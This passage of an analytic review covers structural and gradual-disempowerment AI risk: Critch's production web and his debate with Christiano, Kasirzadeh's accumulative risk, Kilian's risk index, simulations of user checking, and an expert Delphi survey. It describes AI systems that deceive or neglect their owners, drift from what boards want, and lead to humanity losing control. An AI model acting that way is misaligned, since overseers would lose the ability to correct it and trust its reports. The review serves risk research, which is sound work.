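Economic growth could hide the loss of influence. Suppose an economy grows 32-fold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages still rise 3.2-fold, so workers are richer even though they direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI companies' demand for land and energy raised the cost of living fivefold over the same period, total wages would buy 36% less than before. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a scenario in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete,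 so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

Their account of culture draws on theories of cultural evolution. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a custom that badly harms a community tends to disappear when the community loses out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea in circulation without people spreading it. They could also produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

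An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through public text, but this pattern did little harm, and companies now modify their models to suppress it. The cultural part of the argument has the least evidence.

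The evidence about states is better. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff public offices, which gives citizens some bargaining power even under a dictator. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a bad law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Such a government could also use AI to detect and stop protests early. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government does.

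The comparison with oil states supports the claim that governments respond to those they depend on. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue, at least while people still run them.

### When one check weakens another

These institutions can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden from one institution to another. If AI companies take most of the income, for instance, a government can tax them and pay every citizen an allowance. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes, so their security would rest entirely on its goodwill. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct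 control would restrain the government but leave it more exposed to whoever manipulates the voters.

Influence between institutions can also work against the public. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could create a similar loop:

profits from AI → (+) lobbying and advertising → (+) policies that favour automation → (+) profits from AI

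The argument doesn't include an estimate of how strongly this loop amplifies itself. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, since many governments eventually restricted tobacco, though only after many people had died. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that officials and voters still had the power to act then, and that AI might take that power away.

Their proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a restriction cuts into profits, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

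### A sudden end to a slow process

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, perhaps by taking the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to disable power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that distrust one another fail to coordinate a response. The attack is misuse, but society can't absorb it because of the earlier damage.

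Years of small disruptions could raise the loop gain, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, from 0.5 to 0.9. The same initial shock would then lead to ten failures in total instead of two, though no single disruption would have looked decisive.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a different kind of catastrophe from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose control even though institutions may run smoothly and the economy may boom. Breakdowns that spread further each time would be a warning sign of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but gradual disempowerment could proceed without any breakdowns.

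Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its potential for good. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. It also helps with recovery, since a region that escapes the worst can send food, parts and engineers to the others. For the accumulative hypothesis to describe an existential catastrophe, something would also have to prevent people from rebuilding.

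### Relying on advice that nobody can check

People may also lose influence by depending on AI for decisions whose results are hard to judge. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* describes a government office that uses a language model to forecast international politics. The forecasts sound plausible, and events rarely show clearly whether they were right. The staff come to trust the model and do less forecasting themselves, so their own skill declines. This makes them less likely to notice the model's mistakes:

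reliance on AI → (−) human skill → (+) mistakes that people catch → (−) reliance on AI

The loop reinforces itself and can make decisions worse even while the model improves. Suppose a model gives bad advice 10% of the time and skilled analysts catch 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of decisions go wrong. A better model gives bad advice only 5% of the time, but the analysts are now out of practice and catch only 20% of its mistakes, so 4% of decisions go wrong.

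The paper also gives the example of two neighbouring countries whose advisers use the same model. The model recommends that both countries acquire the same piece of land, and since both now value the land highly, neither will back down.

These steps are plausible, but the paper argues for them without measuring them. The case of the Uber operators in Arizona is evidence that people stop watching a machine that rarely fails, but an inattentive driver can still know how to brake, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. To detect a loss of skill, an organisation could have its analysts make some forecasts without AI every year and compare the results. Some lost skills cause little concern, such as accountants' speed at long division, and a decline in forecasting would matter only if no one else caught the errors.

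The paper's doubts about the models' competence date from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Its point about feedback holds up better, because even an excellent adviser is hard to evaluate if the results of its advice take twenty years to appear.

### An economy that no longer needs people

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a social process that runs much the same whichever agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If the person in front stops leading, someone else takes over and the group still arrives. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

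Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies. AI software takes over management, and companies that refuse to use it lose business to faster competitors. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and robotic factories let them build almost anything. Further software replaces the engineers, and within a few years almost no human workers are left. Goods are very cheap, so people have little reason to complain, but even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Industry eventually uses up or destroys resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

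Critch then varies the story so that AI replaces engineers before managers, or so that the banks automate too and keep up with the companies for longer. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever produces fastest, whichever job or company automates first. These variations explain the concept well, but Critch chose their endings, so they don't show that the real economy would reach the same outcome regardless of such details.

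In the online discussion that followed, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that this kind of race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. These figures are personal judgements, and the change between them suggests that there is little evidence to constrain them.

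### Would a loyal AI system give a warning?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought the production web story was mainly about misalignment. He argued that a fully automated, highly efficient company can still pay its profits to its shareholders, who can spend them on whatever they value. If its AI chief executive served the shareholders, it would tell the board where events were heading and ask for help avoiding disaster. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano asked at what point, and by what decision, such a system would stop serving its owners.

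Critch answered with a story about how often an AI chief executive meets with its board. At first it consults the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead because their competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and competition law may stand in the way. In Critch's view, each system has done what its board asked, and the boards have failed to bargain with one another.

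Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and objects to treating a system that is nearly perfect as though it were perfect. If a system has a 99.99% chance of serving its users properly in each decision, its chance of doing so 10,000 times in a row is only 37%:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but said that a system that keeps the board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. A system that noticed and reported its errors could make thousands of them without drifting far.

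Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano and extended the argument to governments. A few large powers control most of the AI industry, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Loyal AI advisers would tell these powers' leaders that unregulated competition could kill everyone, including them. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. He acknowledged that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but considered this unlikely. He also thought his conclusion could change if AI allowed small countries or companies to match the great powers.

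Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, took a position closer to the middle. He thought the story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and would be implausible if either were much less severe. He guessed that extra technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination, but thought a researcher's own interest in one or the other mattered more. Critch agreed with this diagnosis.

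Critch also conceded that better alignment is valuable and would make careless automation less tempting, and he denied that cooperation alone would be enough. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also doubted that the market would make AI systems safe enough, because customers may be happy with a misaligned system that appears to do good work. He supported efforts to improve coordination in general, but was sceptical of much of the technical research that Critch recommended for it.

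### What the dispute depends on

One source of disagreement is how much a company or country loses by looking after people. Christiano thinks it loses very little. In his example, an investor saves 95% of its income in an economy that saves 99%, and by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the investor's share has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the loss is even smaller. The investor's wealth grows by a factor of

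10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so its share falls by 31%. But if looking after people meant saving only 50%, the investor's wealth would grow about 105-fold and it would lose 99% of its share.

Critch agreed that the cost of supporting people is tiny in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when a ruthless group within one country might automate faster and push a rival country to copy it, in steps too small to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why ruthless companies would have a lasting advantage over companies that invested just as heavily but cared about people. Critch suggested that systems with simple goals, such as maximising production, would cooperate with one another more easily. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its secrets to Chinese competitors would lose business, however much both of them valued production. Critch never gave a concrete example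 that answered this, so Christiano's argument is stronger on this point. But the objection doesn't refute the story about board meetings, which doesn't require the companies to cooperate.

Even a loyal adviser helps only if people can act on its advice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest adviser would still have to tell each firm to hurry, unless it could also arrange an agreement that both sides can enforce. Another participant asked why AI chief executives wouldn't do that, and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that aligned systems could design better methods of cooperation themselves. Critch wants people to develop such methods now. His case for a separate research effort is much weaker if aligned systems can do it in time, but stronger if companies give up oversight before their systems are good at negotiation.

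Users may also trust a loyal adviser too much. One commenter imagined governments that let AI systems manage a military confrontation because the systems excel at other tasks. The systems sincerely recommend a strategy of automatic retaliation, which both they and the governments wrongly believe is safe. Shulman answered that a system capable enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. One reason for doubt is that governments would be relying on advice they cannot check, because wars between AI-advised states are too rare for anyone to test the forecasts.

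Ownership matters too, because loyalty to an owner doesn't protect anyone else. Christiano explained why shareholders would keep receiving the profits from automated companies, but many people own few or no shares and live on their wages. He acknowledged that the existing economy serves some people better than others, but considered this a different problem from the one in Critch's story. Taxes could spread the profits more widely, but they would also create the kind of dependence on the state that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Another commenter pointed out that even shareholders may suffer if a company raises its share price by polluting the places where they live.

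Owning capital may not preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so their decline is a better precedent for people losing relative power than for people being unable to feed themselves.

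Alignment would therefore prevent some versions of gradual disempowerment much more reliably than others. It directly addresses AI systems that deceive or neglect their owners, as the companies in the late stages of the production web seem to do. It does less for workers who own nothing, or for governments that understand the danger but can't trust each other to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. Christiano would reply that a system can follow a person's instructions without serving that person, but this is a fair reply only if there is a better option for the system to suggest.

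### The missing resistance

The dispute between Critch and Christiano leaves ordinary people with little to do, which is the main complaint of Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that makes matters worse. Their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although past technologies provoked conflict and people often changed how they were used. Job losses could start a balancing loop:

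job losses → (+) political opposition → (+) limits on AI → (−) job losses

The opposition might begin well before AI replaces most workers, because people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if the bank is sound. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to transform it. Early opposition would make a slow, smooth decline in human influence less likely, but the conflict itself could do great damage.

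Neither account gives much attention to people organising against AI, but both include balancing feedback, contrary to the criticism. Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes and revolts at length, and argue that AI would weaken them. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. The disagreement is about timing, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers, and a protest only while the police might refuse to disperse it. People will still have most of this power if they object to the first large job losses, but they may have very little of it left if rising wages and cheap goods keep them content until automation is nearly complete.

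## Attempts to measure and simulate structural risk

People can't object early to a loss of influence unless somebody notices it, and a slow loss is easy to miss. Measuring the forces behind it every year could reveal a trend. Kilian proposes an index for this purpose, along with computer simulations to explore where the trends might lead.

### Trust, power and incentives

Kilian traces structural risks to three drivers: trust, power and incentives. Each includes its opposite, such as distrust or loss of control. The drivers affect one another. For example, a government that distrusts its rival has more reason to seek power over it.

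Kilian maps the drivers onto levels of society, from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. A permissive policy on open models gives more power to individuals. Power also operates at the level of states, as when one adopts military AI because it expects a rival to do so. Growing reliance on AI begins with individuals' incentives and can end as a worldwide shift in who makes decisions. The map is meant to help policymakers find the level at which to intervene. For example, a regulator can relieve market pressure on every company in a country but can't create trust between two governments.

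The map works better as a checklist than as a way of sorting cases. When market pressure leads a company to skip safety standards, Kilian lists the case under trust, although market pressure looks more like an incentive. Uber's removal of the second operator could go under all three drivers. The company wanted more test miles, its new chief executive had the power to close the project, and its supervisors trusted the remaining operators too much. If most cases fit every driver, we can't use the labels to decide which driver to change.

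### An index without scores

The proposed index resembles the political risk indices that governments and companies use to judge a country's stability. It has four dimensions, each with two variables:

| Dimension | Variables | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion | Pace of AI development; spread across people, industries and states | Whether developers openly release the most capable models |
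| Integration | Commercial use; military use | Press reports of AI in combat; defence budgets |
| AI policy | Progress on safety policy; failures and refusals | Laws enacted; adherence to treaties; corruption ratings |
| Dependence | Individuals' reliance on AI; organisations' reliance on AI | Demand for skilled workers; measures of automation |

An analyst would convert the measures to a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and combine them into a total for a country or the world. Kilian offers the index as an example and does not compute it. Computing it would require choosing how much weight to give each dimension, and that choice can determine which country looks more dangerous.

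Take two invented countries. Country A uses AI heavily but regulates it well, while country B uses it moderately and barely regulates it. High scores mean more risk, so the policy score measures the gap in policy:

| | Diffusion | Integration | Policy gap | Dependence | Equal weights | Policy gap counted double |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

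A is riskier if all dimensions are weighted equally, but B becomes riskier once the policy gap counts about 1.3 times as much as each of the other dimensions. There is no obvious way to find out whether the right weight is 1.2 or 1.4.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst combines the scores. An average lets good policy make up for heavy use of AI, point for point. If the dimensions amplify one another, as Kilian's emphasis on feedback loops suggests, it might be better to multiply them. The products are 1,008 for A and 1,125 for B, so B now ranks as riskier even though every dimension has the same weight.

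Double counting is another problem. Kilian admits that organisations' dependence on AI is "quite similar to integration", since both increase when companies hand more of their work to AI. If an analyst dropped dependence for this reason, A and B would tie at 6.3, so A's lead under equal weights comes entirely from counting much the same thing twice.

Most of the evidence would also consist of proxies, which stand in for things that are harder to measure. Press reports of military AI, for example, can increase because journalists have become more interested, or decrease because an army has become more secretive. Kilian wants to count policies that governments carry out as well as proposals, but it is hard to judge from a distance whether a policy is being carried out, as Arizona's largely inactive committee on self-driving cars shows. Kilian accepts that experts would have to use judgement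 to turn such evidence into numbers.

A score for each country also leaves out the relations between countries. Two countries that each score 5 could be close allies or on the verge of war. Trust has no dimension of its own, even though it is one of Kilian's three drivers and Kilian says measures of trust across alliances would be vital.

Researchers could validate the index by calculating scores from the data available in 2020 and checking whether high-scoring countries later suffered more of a particular harm, such as serious AI accidents. Countries that use more AI will probably have more of these accidents anyway, so the index would have to predict them better than a simple measure of AI use does. This method would not work for wars between major powers or the collapse of institutions, because such events are too rare. Until someone has tested the total score, it would be safer to publish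 the eight variables separately, since a government could still learn something from seeing that dependence is rising and policy is weakening.

### Simulating users and developers

Researchers use simulations to explore how the conditions an index describes at one moment might change. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individual decision-makers, called agents, which represent people or organisations rather than AI agents. The researcher gives each agent a set of possible actions, a rule for choosing between them and a payoff for each result. The agents interact and adjust their choices repeatedly, often thousands of times. The researcher then changes one assumption and runs the simulation again to see what difference it makes.

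Kilian suggests using companies, states and malicious actors as agents, with scores from the index as starting conditions, but warns that a model with too many agents and too much complexity loses its value. Published models are much narrower. *Navigating Paradox in AI Governance* (Yamashita, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of governing AI inside organisations. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 users and 100 developers to find out when developers learn to make safe systems.

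Each developer in this model chooses whether to make its system safe or unsafe, and earns 4 in every round in which a user adopts the system. Making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, while an unsafe system reduces it by 0.1 if a user adopts it. Users gain 4 from a safe system and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one.

Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of three strategies that begin by adopting and checking. In the first, they check every round and stop using a system that turns out to be unsafe. In the second, they check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. In the third, they give up on a developer after three unsafe rounds and then check only a quarter of the time whether it has improved.

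The computer pairs users and developers at random for games of ten rounds. After each game, an agent moves its estimate of the payoff from the strategy it used 5% of the way towards the payoff it received. If the estimate was 3 and the payoff was 3.5, the new estimate is 3.025. The agent usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but 1% of the time it picks one at random so it keeps learning about the others. Bashir and colleagues averaged the results of 50 simulations.

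The payoffs explain why a few vigilant users can protect everyone. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round from anyone who keeps using its system. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but a user who checks leaves after the first round, which brings the average over ten rounds down to 0.39. If a fraction *q* of users check and the rest always adopt, safety pays better when

3.5 > 3.9(1 − *q*) + 0.39*q*, or *q* > 0.11

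So only about one user in nine needs to check. But checking is a burden, and users who don't check benefit just as much from a safe system, so each would prefer to leave the checking to others.

In the simulation, developers learned to make safe systems when checking did not reduce users' payoffs. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 1, a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, more users adopted AI without checking, but enough still checked to keep developers making safe systems. At a reduction of 1.5, more developers made unsafe systems. At 2, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users stopped adopting AI.

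Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires affordable checking and penalties larger than the extra cost of safety. In their simulation, however, developers became safe even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, as long as checking was cheap, because they would otherwise have lost customers. The condition on penalties comes from a separate mathematical analysis of when a population can stay in a state where every system is safe and every user adopts without checking. Only the penalty restrains developers in that state, because nobody checks.

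The same analysis produces cycles when a check costs 0.5:

checking → (+) safe systems → (−) checking

Users stop checking AI systems once the systems are safe, developers take advantage of this, and users start checking again. This balancing loop overshoots, as maize planting can.

The cost of checking at which safety collapses depends heavily on how the agents learn. When agents tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When agents moved their estimates by 20% after each game instead of 5%, every developer was unsafe at a cost of 1.5. When they also experimented less, safety collapsed at a cost of 1. Raising the cost of checking reduced safety in every version, which is some reason to believe the general result. But a regulator can't use the model to work out how low that cost has to be, because nobody has shown which of these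 settings resembles real users and companies.

The model also leaves out much of what earlier sections described. Any user is equally likely to meet any developer, checking always reveals the truth, and the regulator only imposes a fixed penalty. Developers don't compete for customers. The results support policies that make checking easier, such as independent audits and standard documentation, but they don't show whether these policies would still work under strong competition.

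### How to check a simulation

More elaborate models can include competition, but they are harder to validate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors, the media and an organisation that publishes benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). In some runs, language models make decisions for the companies, regulator and investors. In others, these agents follow fixed rules.

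Dave and colleagues examined what happens when the organisation keeps its test questions and scoring secret, so that companies can't tailor their models to the tests. With secret tests, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three. One of those three tested clinical reasoning. Its secret version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, at which the companies' models were stronger, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to customers.

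As with countries A and B, the result depends on weights that the researchers chose. When they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the gap on the clinical test never widened in the runs with fixed rules. Dave and colleagues label each assumption as fitted to data, based on related evidence or stipulated, and they write that their simulation "predicts no real market". The runs with language models and the runs with fixed rules agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on how the agents make decisions, but both kinds of run use the same scoring, so their agreement can't show that the scoring is realistic.

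Language models that play companies in simulations need to be tested for whether they can play the game competently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes simulated AI races in which language models recalled the rules well but tracked the game poorly and miscalculated their expected payoffs. If such a model takes a reckless risk, the cause may be bad arithmetic instead of competitive pressure. Researchers can compare simulated races with experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which reports that participants who fell behind chose less safe development. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weak teams sometimes take the most risk. However, the finding came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, and the race was short and simple.

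For now, simulations are more useful for finding ways a policy could go wrong than for estimating how likely it is to do so. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments use them to look for such problems in a rule before it affects anyone.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 272 experts who study the risks, from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

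The study covered 24 risks, two of which are close to this subject. "Competitive dynamics" is the study's name for race dynamics between AI developers or states. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of certain groups. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average chances of catastrophic harm by 2030 were:

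| Risk | No additional measures (95% confidence interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | about 7% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | about 11% |

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy. These outcomes differ greatly in severity, so an expert who expected AI to cause a very expensive financial crisis could have given the same answer as one who expected it to help start a world war.

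Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference may come from how catastrophe was defined. The tournaments' threshold was 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was 1 million deaths or a large enough financial loss, so both sets of figures could be right. Saeri and colleagues also chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and note that specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than the best forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The study can't separate the effect of the definition from that of the participants.

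Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth. Only 68 of the experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralization. An average can also hide disagreement. An average of 16.6% could mean that every expert chose roughly that number, or that a fifth chose 60% and the rest less than 6%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

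Nor can we add the risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues caution against this kind of inference because the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, any resulting deaths could count three times, under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Kilian's index also has a double-counting problem, but it is more serious here.

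The difference between the two scenarios may be more informative than either percentage. Pragmatic measures cut the estimated risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two fifths. The two risks began at similar levels, so a higher starting point is unlikely to explain the larger fall. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to benefit from it. But the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped, and the study did not specify the measures, so some experts may have imagined a voluntary standard and others a binding treaty.

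## Does the structural framing explain anything more?

The expert survey listed race dynamics as one of 24 risks. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) gives incentives a much larger role. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural, like climate change. He points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about misaligned AI, tells stories of doom in which teams race one another and cut corners when they should know better.

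### Is "accident" an excuse?

Krueger expects companies to release AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because other people will bear much of the harm. If a release ends in disaster, calling it an accident makes it sound unpredictable, although the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Krueger mainly objects to people presenting accidents and misuse as the only two options.

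Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anybody. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associates the word with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX: people call its crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Another reader disagreed, saying that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

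Rob Bensinger thought "accident" sounded too minor for the end of humanity. He didn't want to replace it with "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that the alternative makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

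The readers also disagreed about whether it is useful to distinguish intended from unintended harm, which is a more important question than the tone of a word. Byrnes wanted to separate two cases in which an AI system kills everyone. In the first, the people who switched it on did not want that to happen, and in the second they did. Newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about the second case, even after Byrnes has told them repeatedly that he means the first. Bensinger drew the line in the same place. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator failed to align an AI system and it killed everyone, because the dictator's wishes had no influence on the result.

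Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the distinction between accident and misuse is less clear than it looks. Later in the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Byrnes described a case that is neither. Two countries fight a war with advanced AI, each system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything, but he regarded such cases as exceptions that can usually be set aside, while Krueger thinks incentives are central.

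Both distinctions can be useful because they help us answer different questions. We can tell whether better alignment would have helped by asking whether the AI did what its operators wanted. Asking why the operators took the risk lets us tell whether other operators would take it too. The exchange contains no evidence about how often the second question matters more, so we can't conclude from it whether most of the risk is structural.

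### Three causes that work together

Krueger had also objected to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* for calling the Uber crash partly an accident. He found it hard to believe the engineers had not realised their decision would make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed and went further in an undated comment under the piece, writing that the concept of structural risk now seemed mostly to introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. One could call a harm structural if incentives mostly caused it, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" means.

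This difficulty has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it faces strong commercial pressure and has careless managers, but only a 1% chance if either is missing. Removing the pressure would lower the risk by 9 percentage points, and so would replacing the managers instead. These reductions add up to 18 points, but the whole risk is only 10, so we can't divide it into a share due to pressure and a share due to carelessness.

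Krueger's claim about the "large majority" of existential risk could mean that better incentives would remove most of that risk. If so, better engineering could also remove most of it.

### The legal scale

In the same exchange, Krueger suggested borrowing a scale from law, which has several levels between deliberate harm and pure bad luck. The examples here imagine a company that releases a model and thereby makes large-scale fraud easier:

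| Level | What the company knew or wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the harm | It built the model for fraudsters |
| Oblique intent | It knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Its tests left no real doubt, but it wanted the revenue |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of harm | Its tests found a danger and it went ahead |
| Negligence | It should have known there was a chance | It ran no tests |
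| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | Thorough tests found nothing |

The law defines these levels more strictly than this short version does. Educate Change's *Mens Rea*, a study guide to criminal law, defines oblique intent as covering results that were virtually certain. The Federalist Society's *The Role of Intention in Torts* describes recklessness in the law of civil wrongs as consciously disregarding a fairly obvious and significant risk. Taking a known risk can also be justified, so surgeons aren't reckless just because they know that some patients will die on the operating table.

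Most of the cases that worry Krueger would count as recklessness or negligence, so the scale describes them better than "accident" or "misuse" does. The scale also removes one reason for calling a harm "structural", since people sometimes use that word only because the harm was foreseeable but not planned.

But the scale applies to only one person or company at a time. We can use it to conclude that ten developers were all reckless, but not to explain why they were reckless in the same year. We also can't infer from a person's degree of fault how much a change in their behaviour would achieve. A motorist who understands climate change knows for certain that driving adds carbon dioxide to the air, yet the climate would be practically the same if that motorist stayed at home. A reckless engineer at a dam, by contrast, might be the only person who could have prevented a flood.

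### Engineers who already study management

Safety engineers have long looked beyond the person who made the last mistake. One reader of Krueger's post asked where the word "structural" came from, since system safety uses "systemic". Another recalled that Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in that field, defines an accident as roughly an unplanned and undesired loss, which covers negligence as well as bad luck.

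In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for operators, and operators for the machinery. Each level needs reports from the one below to tell whether the limits are holding. After an accident, investigators ask what the people at each level were supposed to do, what they did, what they believed at the time, and why their decisions seemed sensible.

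Leveson and colleagues applied the method to a disaster in the small town of Walkerton, Ontario. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The operators were at fault for using too little chlorine and falsifying their records, but provincial policy also contributed. The province had stopped testing towns' water in 1996, amid budget cuts, and had not required private laboratories to report bad results to the health authorities. A laboratory found the contamination and told only the water utility, whose manager concealed it.

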